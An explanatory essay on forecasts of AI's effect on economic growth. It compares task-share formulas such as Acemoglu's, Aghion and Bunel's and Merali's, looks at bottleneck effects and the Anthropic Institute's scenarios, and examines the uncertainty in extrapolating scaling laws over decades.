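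Nearly all the growth comes from accumulating AI capital. The proofs accompanying *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* show that AI raises long-run growth even when β is zero, as long as AI capital grows faster than the number of human researchers.

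## Growth forecasts built on task shares and cost savings

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth leave out compute. They estimate what share of the economy's work AI will affect and how much cheaper that work will become, then multiply the two. This method avoids the automation function and the compute threshold, the least certain parts of GATE, but it doesn't show how growth changes as models improve. Merali tried to account for those improvements by putting a scaling slope into the most widely used version of the formula.

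### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If the cost of one activity falls slightly, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that percentage fall multiplied by the activity's share of output. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of output and becomes 20 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 1 per cent fewer resources. For AI, the formula is

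TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour share

An exposed task is one that AI could speed up considerably. The labour share comes in because AI saves wages but not the cost of the buildings and equipment that the same tasks need. In the 2024 working paper, Acemoglu's inputs gave a gain over ten years of

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

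or about 0.7 per cent, which adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. The first two factors imply that AI affects 4.6 per cent of all tasks within the decade.

The 19.9 per cent comes from task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who asked which tasks American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. The 27 per cent is an average from experiments with customer-service agents and writers. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a compendium of such estimates, Acemoglu thinks even 0.7 per cent may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and AI will probably save less on tasks where the right decision depends heavily on context. This adjustment lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53 per cent.

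All these inputs describe AI at about the time of the studies, so the result is closer to an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would add once firms had adopted it than to a forecast of what AI will add by 2034.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with other studies as inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range they consider reasonable |
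|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | – |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the gap between the two results comes from the share of tasks exposed, about a third from profitability and a sixth from the cost saving. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 per cent exposure figure from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. The largest disagreement is therefore partly about how to define exposure, which better measurements of AI would not settle.

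Acemoglu's estimate that 23 per cent of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate is based on AI getting no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which would make about half of exposed tasks profitable to automate after a decade, according to Svanberg's projections. A fall of 50 per cent a year would raise the share to 80 per cent. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen by more than 90 per cent a year, so Acemoglu's figure looks too low. But firms also have to adapt AI to their work and check its output, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

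Aghion and Bunel also made a rough historical comparison. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matched that of digital technology in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8 points. In both cases the boost ends once the technology has spread.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By Cunningham's summary, this makes 40 per cent of GDP exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. But it keeps Acemoglu's assumption that only 23 per cent of exposed work is profitable to automate, and projects productivity only 1.5 per cent higher in 2035.

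### Adding a scaling slope

Merali keeps Acemoglu's exposure and labour share but replaces the 27 per cent saving with a figure that grows as models improve. It starts from the experiment's estimate that AI raises earnings per minute by 81.3 per cent, and assumes that task times keep falling by 8 per cent a year. After five years, tasks take 0.92⁵, or 66 per cent, of the time they take with today's AI. The productivity gain is then 1.813/0.66 − 1, or about 175 per cent, which Merali uses as the average for the decade:

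0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

The result, a gain of about 20 per cent, is 28 times Acemoglu's.

The formula requires a cost saving, but 175 per cent is a productivity gain. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 per cent of the time for the same work, so the saving is 64 per cent. Savings cannot exceed 100 per cent, so even if AI did every exposed task for nothing, the formula would give 0.199 × 0.57, or 11 per cent. Merali's result exceeds this maximum. The mistake matters little for small gains, since a productivity gain of 27 per cent is a saving of 21 per cent.

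Merali also drops the profitability factor, reasoning that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. This table shows the effect of both changes. Only the first row is Merali's own calculation.

| Calculation | Productivity gain over a decade |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| With the 64% saving | 7.2% |
| With the 64% saving, half of exposed tasks profitable | 3.6% |
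| With the 64% saving, 23% of exposed tasks profitable | 1.7% |
| With today's models only (a 45% saving), all exposed tasks profitable | 5.1% |

The last row shows that the scaling slope contributes little. Once AI has removed most of the cost of a task, further progress can save only what is left. Five years of better models raise the result from 5.1 to 7.2 per cent, and ten years would raise it to 8.6 per cent. The ten-year figure is arguably the better one to use, since the formula measures the total gain by the end of the decade. These figures share the weaknesses of the experiment, including a starting gain of 81 per cent that is probably too high.

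A scaling slope would matter much more if it applied to the formula's first factor, the share of tasks exposed to AI. If better models raised that share from 20 to 60 per cent, the gain would triple. But Merali's experiments measured how much faster people work on tasks that AI can already help with, so they can't be used to estimate a slope for the share of exposed tasks.

### When some tasks hold back the rest

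Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When this elasticity is below one, tasks are complements, as in GATE. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes such an economy as having "weak links", because the tasks that are hardest to improve limit total output.

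Suppose that the economy has two equally important groups of tasks, that AI can do only the first, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

where x and y are the amounts of each group of tasks, both 1 at the start. The table keeps y at 1, which means that displaced workers do not move to the second group.

| Amount of the automated tasks (x) | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 1 |
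|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output at most doubles, even if half of all tasks become free. If all the displaced workers moved to the other half, the output of those tasks would double and the limit would rise to four times the original output.

Spending also shifts towards tasks that AI cannot do. When x reaches 10 in this example, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from half to 9 per cent, because their price falls faster than the quantity people buy rises. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why farming is now a small part of rich economies despite its huge productivity gains. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay steady even as automation approaches 100 per cent of tasks. In their simulation, AI takes over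 a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of national income in the long run.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Making all software free would raise output by only a limited amount.

The elasticity also affects the corrected version of Merali's projection. If every exposed task is profitable and displaced workers find other work, an exact calculation gives a gain of 9.7 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2 per cent with an elasticity of 1. The published 19.9 per cent would be right if the elasticity were 2, which means buyers would shift their spending strongly towards whatever AI made cheaper. Forecasters who allow for bottlenecks usually assume an elasticity below 1.

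Bottlenecks matter less when AI's gains are modest. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected gains for 65 American industries. Even after allowing for Baumol's effect between industries, they found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September, presents a model that extends Acemoglu's formula. It sets the elasticity across tasks at 0.5 and considers only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs. To a first approximation, the TFP gain is the labour share, 0.6, multiplied by the first three rows of this table.

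| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per use (natural logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
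| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model's economy grows by 2 per cent a year. GDP rises more than TFP because machines take over part of the work and firms build more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

In this model, the team sets the pace of AI by choosing values for 2030, without using a scaling law. All three scenarios start from estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. The first figure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the second is a judgement based on government surveys of firms. S-shaped curves connect these starting points to the 2030 values. The 50 per cent in the extreme scenario is near the top of the range that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible, but the team attaches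 no probability to any scenario.

The 15.4 per cent growth comes from the speed of the change. AI's share of the economy's work, found by multiplying the first two rows, rises from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 30 per cent three and a half years later, compared with 4 per cent in the modest scenario. Most of the faster growth is a one-time gain that arrives over a few years, so it would fade once AI had spread through cognitive work, unless AI also took over physical work or greatly sped up research.

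Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound, since better technology in their model does not lead to further automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several outside economists also thought the model might understate the effect on research. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the available data.

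### Large gains in capability, moderate growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they reject the technologists' growth forecasts. They consider growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline.

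They advise readers to think about how rich the economy will be before thinking about its growth rate. GDP would double in 15 years if it grew 4.7 per cent a year, and would increase tenfold over the same period if it grew 16.6 per cent a year. People who readily accept a double-digit growth rate might hesitate to predict a tenfold increase in GDP.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

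- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition repeats the bottleneck argument. Demand may shift to services that people want other people to provide, jobs too messy to automate fully, or goods that need scarce land and materials.

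Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their essay makes, because they would still win if growth reached 12 per cent.

### The case for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas concede that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers as well, output can grow in proportion to capital, and part of that output can pay for more machines. In the simplest version,

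growth = investment rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

The Anthropic Institute's model has about 29 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital, and capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, full automation at that ratio gives growth of only 2 per cent. At the same investment rate, growth of 15 per cent would take 80 cents of output per dollar of capital, or $1.80 if the capital wore out as fast as computer chips do in GATE. Explosive growth therefore depends on machines that can do all the work and are cheap relative to the work they do.

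Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's. An AI workforce can grow very quickly, because the economy can build more of it. A larger workforce also produces more ideas, which everyone can use, so doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output. And if automation happens within a short period, all of its benefit arrives within a few years. They also examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, though it could still be unlikely.

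The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues may be better evidence that such growth is possible. In that scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent even though tasks are complements, physical work is not automated and research hardly speeds up. Moll and Imas's fifth condition therefore seems unnecessary for a short burst of double-digit growth. Potlogea and Ho add that economists who keep adding bottlenecks to a model until growth looks normal may be forcing the answer they want.

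But the scenario depends on people increasing their use of AI from 10 to 60 per cent of the work it affects within three and a half years. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, because factories first had to reorganise around it. AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but nobody has yet seen it reorganise work across the economy at close to the speed the scenario assumes.

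### A dispute about AI or about economics

The forecasts in Cunningham's compendium range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates that a similar range amounts to a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

Much of the variation among these forecasts comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes that it will affect 4.6 per cent of tasks. Goldman Sachs, which forecasts 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth, assumes that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with growth of 18 per cent, AI can do every task within 20 years. Given their different assumptions about AI, these forecasts could all be correct about its economic effects.

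The range also overstates how much people's expectations differ. Its top figure, 30 points, comes from GATE, but GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect such growth in the United States within ten years. Several other entries show what would follow from a scenario without estimating how likely it is.

A better test is to ask people to assume the same AI progress and then compare their growth forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did this in a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Without a scenario to assume, the median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that, under this scenario, economists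 expected growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario produces growth of 15.4 per cent, even though its AI is less capable and does not automate physical work.

So the camps also disagree about economics, particularly about how quickly firms will use what AI can do. In the Anthropic Institute's formula, the TFP gain is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, because AI affects 2.5 times as large a share of tasks, saves 2.7 times as much on each use and is used 3 times as widely. As a rough estimate, the extreme scenario's AI with the modest scenario's rate of use would produce a gain of about 5 per cent instead of 14.

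## What happens when a scaling exponent is projected over decades

Developers usually extend a scaling law by one or two orders of magnitude of compute before a new training run tests it. Chinchilla used about 190 times the compute of DeepMind's largest fixed budget, and GPT-3 followed OpenAI's loss trend for two further orders of magnitude. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives an example of accurate extrapolation in several inputs at once, to one order of magnitude beyond the data. Economic projections go much further. Davidson's threshold for full automation is a little over twelve orders of magnitude above Chinchilla's compute.

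The calculations that follow show how errors grow over such distances. They are illustrative, and none comes from the studies whose figures it uses.

### The floor takes over

The table compares OpenAI's compute law with the two fits to DeepMind's runs, assuming compute rises to 10¹² times Chinchilla's. It gives total loss as a percentage of its starting value because OpenAI and DeepMind used different tokenisers.

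| Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Total loss, OpenAI's law | Total loss, original fit | Total loss, refit | Reducible loss, original fit (nats) | Reducible loss, refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| 10³ | 71% | 92% | 94% | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| 10⁶ | 50% | 90% | 93% | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 10¹² | 25% | 88% | 92% | 0.003 | 0.001 |

OpenAI's law sets no lower limit on the loss above zero, so it predicts a fall to a quarter of the starting value, from about 1.7 nats to 0.43. The model would then typically give the right token a probability of about 65 per cent, which is hard to believe because text is full of names and arbitrary choices. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail long before this point.

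The two fits with a floor leave almost no reducible loss, and their estimates of what remains differ by only 0.002 nats. Their estimates of the floor, the irreducible loss E, differ by 0.12 nats, about 60 times as much, so nearly all of the difference between the two forecasts comes from E. *Small-Scale Experiments* shows the same problem with repeated samples of 128 small training runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. Such estimates become reliable only once the curve begins to level off.

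Loss also stops being useful for telling models apart. Under the original fit, going from 10⁹ to 10¹² times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.006 nats, about a tenth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The two models would have nearly the same loss even if the first could do half of all human work and the second could do all of it.

More careful fitting helps only up to a point. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines cases in which several sets of parameters match the measured losses equally well, so the set an analyst gets depends on the fitting software. Two analysts who fit the same formula to the same runs could then publish different long-range forecasts.

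The effect of an error in the exponent also grows with the length of the projection. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is wrong by about 2 per cent after one order of magnitude of compute and by about 32 per cent after twelve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with simulated runs and an error band that widens with the logarithm of compute. That band still depends on the assumptions that the floor is known and that the power law is correct.

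### Compute cannot keep growing at this rate

If training compute grew fourfold a year, slightly slower than Epoch AI's estimate of the recent pace, it would increase by a factor of 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, in thirty years. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the largest run after thirty years of growth from that level would take about 6 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

*GATE* caps the world's usable computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on the highest theoretical efficiency of the present type of chip and 1 per cent of the solar energy that Earth receives. If training compute grew fourfold each year, a single training run would pass the cap in about 19 years. After thirty years, a run would be about three million times the cap and would need about 29,000 years' worth of all the sunlight Earth receives.

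Money would run out earlier. Grok 4's training compute equals a year's output from about $500 million worth of chips, assuming each chip costs $30,000 and performs 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, the budget must grow 2.7-fold each year for compute to grow fourfold. After about 12 years, the chips for one run would cost as much as the world now produces in a year.

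A long projection needs a theory of when growth in inputs will slow, and this theory can matter more than the scaling exponent. Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year. A forecaster who gets the date of the slowdown wrong by five years will be wrong about compute by a factor of 32 at every date after both the predicted and actual slowdowns.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a slowdown follows OpenAI's spending projections only until 2030. After that, it also assumes a constant growth rate, with compute continuing to grow at its 2029–2030 rate.

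Growth shows some early signs of slowing. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's data centres grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 by the end of 2027, they will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The 12-gigawatt figure is an illustrative reading of OpenAI's internal forecast, and Epoch AI considers the data too limited to establish a stable trend.

### A small slope with a large standard error

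In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, each tenfold increase in a model's training compute lowered the natural logarithm of task time by 0.061 (standard error 0.059). The next table extrapolates that trend.

| Increase in compute | Central estimate of task time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6% less | 16% less to 6% more |
| 1,000 times | 17% less | 41% less to 18% more |
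| 10¹⁰ times | 46% less | 83% less to 74% more |

After ten orders of magnitude, the interval runs from people working about six times as fast to people taking 74 per cent longer. The error grows this quickly because it is in the slope, and a slope that is too steep adds the same error at every step. Random variation between models would partly cancel out.

Few people would find the slow end of that interval plausible, and other evidence can narrow it. Pooling this estimate with the one from Merali's experiment with translators, weighted by precision, gives a range of about 1.3 to 4 times as fast. But pooling assumes that compute affects translating a passage and evaluating a contract equally, which neither experiment tested.

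Even a statistically significant estimate can give a wide range of projections over decades. Merali estimates that task time falls by about 8 per cent for each later year of model release, and this result is statistically significant. Merali notes that after ten years at this rate, the productivity gain would exceed 300 per cent, so people with AI would work more than four times as fast as people without it. At the two ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval, they would work 1.9 times or 9 times as fast. Over thirty years, the same interval implies that today's gain could grow by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to about 120.

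### The conditions change

Researchers usually estimate an exponent while holding the data, the training method and the way people use the model roughly constant. Over decades, investment and prices change all three. Investment pays for better data and for researchers who change the methods. Lower prices lead people to use models for other kinds of work, and heavy use encourages developers to train smaller models for longer. AI systems also do a growing part of the research that improves AI.

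*Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that changing the data or the training method can change the curve itself. An error band around the old curve does not account for such a change. The Lucas critique describes a related problem in economics, where a relation measured under one set of policies may not hold after people adapt to another.

Suppose better algorithms now triple the efficiency of training each year. The logarithmic growth rate of efficiency could stay constant, fall by a tenth each year as ideas get harder to find, or rise by a tenth each year because AI systems help with the research.

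| Years from now | Total gain if the pace falls | If it stays constant | If it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 59,000 | 40 million |
| 20 | 16,000 | 3.5 billion | 2 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the three paths are nearly the same. Nobody could distinguish them with present methods, since Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. After ten years, the highest path is about 30,000 times the lowest. The last figure in the table is absurd, and progress would presumably reach some limit first, but nobody could tell from the early data where that limit is.

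Genewein and colleagues describe this as a race between forces that speed progress up and forces that slow it down. The outcome depends on the difference between their growth rates, which is hard to measure at the start. They add that no one can fit a model to earlier cases of AI improving itself, because there are none. The essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* leaves open whether automated AI research will produce a singularity, a steeper trend or a one-time boost, or merely help sustain the present trend.

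Forecasts can also affect the progress they try to predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic predictions attract funding and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or encouraging complacency. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

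Some trends do last for decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a total of more than ten orders of magnitude. An economist who extended that trend in the 1960s would have been right, though the forecast would have seemed reckless at the time. The loss trend for language models has also continued past many predictions that it would end, but each test has extended it by one or two orders of magnitude.

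The alternatives to extrapolation have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. People who reject extrapolation but expect AI's effect on the economy to stay small are also projecting a trend.

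Some conclusions also hold even if the projection is far off. If the fourfold yearly fall in computing costs that Genewein and colleagues estimate stopped after five years, AI work that costs $1 billion today would still end up costing about $1 million. A claim that existing abilities will become cheap therefore depends much less on how long the trend lasts than a claim about the date of full automation does.

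Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a weaker precedent than it seems. It held partly because the semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Expectations may coordinate investment in AI in the same way, but that investment can't exceed what the economy produces.

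Moore's law also describes an input. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that American output per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year while Moore's law implied growth of about 40 per cent. Someone who had correctly predicted the progress of chips would still have needed a separate theory to predict its effect on output. A long-run trend can also pause for years. In the essay's graph of computer chess, the ratings of programs rose along a roughly straight line over the long run but plateaued from about 1997 to 2007. A forecaster in the middle of that decade could easily have concluded that the trend was over.

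The essay defends extrapolation on narrower grounds, treating models' poorer performance on messy real work as a constant factor that would leave the doubling time of their horizons unchanged. This is a sensible argument for projections a few years ahead. For simplicity, the essay assumes that horizons double every six months, though it notes that progress might have sped up. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about a million and the second by about ten billion.

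### Shorter horizons and wider ranges

The simplest remedy is to forecast over a shorter period. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds scaling laws much more reliable near the data they were fitted to, and the successful tests of loss curves reached one or two orders of magnitude beyond that data. At fivefold annual growth, two orders of magnitude take just under three years. A forecaster who stops there can also learn from mistakes quickly.

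*Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends holding back some of the runs to test the fitted curve, repeating runs with different random starting points, and checking whether the errors drift in one direction. Economists could test growth models in the same way by fitting them to data up to 2023 and comparing their projections with data for 2026. This would test only short-range projections, but plans for power stations, pension systems and schools must extend well past three years.

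Another remedy is to replace each single number with a probability distribution. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) does this for learning curves, including curves that start flat or change slope, because a developer deciding whether to pay for more data needs to know how uncertain the gain is. This deals well with statistical error, as in Merali's case, but it helps less when the formula is unknown, because the distribution covers only the kinds of curve that the analyst allowed.

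A projection also has to account for how its inputs vary together, as the floor and exponent of a loss curve do. GATE's online version offers sets of inputs at their 5th or 95th percentiles. If an analyst sets every input to its 95th percentile, the outcome is much rarer than one in twenty unless the inputs move together.

Even a good distribution is hard to summarize. Suppose effective compute is equally likely to grow threefold, tenfold or thirtyfold a year. After ten years, the median growth is a factor of 10 billion, but the mean is about 20,000 times larger because the fastest case contributes nearly all of it. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that neither the mean nor the median may be much use to decision-makers.

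### Scenarios and models that revise beliefs

Both large 2026 reviews favour working with several possible futures. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise around point estimates. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability. Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put more weight on quantitative modelling. They recommend running different kinds of model side by side, combining their results and revising them often.

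Scenarios work better than distributions for problems such as a change in the shape of the curve or a collapse in investment. Their weakness is that they don't show how much a government should spend on preparing for each one. Sarma and colleagues suggest conditional forecasts, which show how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. They also want planners to set triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

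Triggers can arrive sooner than institutions expect. METR's 27-hour horizon is about three and a half working days. At the current doubling time, it would reach two working weeks in about six months, although only at 50 per cent success and on tasks tidier than most real projects. The RAND team considers annual reviews too slow if AI could transform the economy in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking many indicators continuously, including how well models do on private tests and how much AI companies use AI in their own research.

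A model can also allow for beliefs to be revised as AI progresses. GATE's uncertainty add-on gives its planner several possible automation curves, each with a probability. As AI automates more tasks, the planner discards the curves that no longer match and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the planner initially thinks automation is equally likely to stop at 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of tasks, the probability of full automation stays at a quarter until AI passes 30 per cent, then rises to a third. It rises to a half when AI passes 50 per cent and to one when AI passes 70 per cent.

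Making the planner uncertain about how far automation will go is an improvement on perfect foresight, but the planner can only become more optimistic, because the true curve in the model always reaches 100 per cent. In the version that Potlogea and Ho ran, the planner starts out believing there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent, and becomes certain of full automation as soon as AI passes that mark. The GATE team chose this design because it wanted to study the transition to full automation, and because the planner would immediately reject any curve with a different early shape.

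That reasoning assumes the planner can see the exact share of tasks that AI can do. Real forecasters have only rough estimates, so curves with different slopes and thresholds would remain plausible for years. Revising the forecast helps even less before automation starts to rise, because all the curves are flat until they reach their thresholds. A more useful version would give the planner several possible thresholds and noisy measurements. The planner would then probably make smaller early investments, and the forecasts would stay uncertain for longer.

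Outside checks could catch errors that a model's developers overlook. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication of the main compute-based forecasts and recommend the kind of adversarial testing that climate and macroeconomic models receive. Besiroglu's team found the fault in DeepMind's published fit by reconstructing data from a graph. Growth models have more assumptions than the five-parameter formula DeepMind fitted, and fewer people have looked for faults in them.
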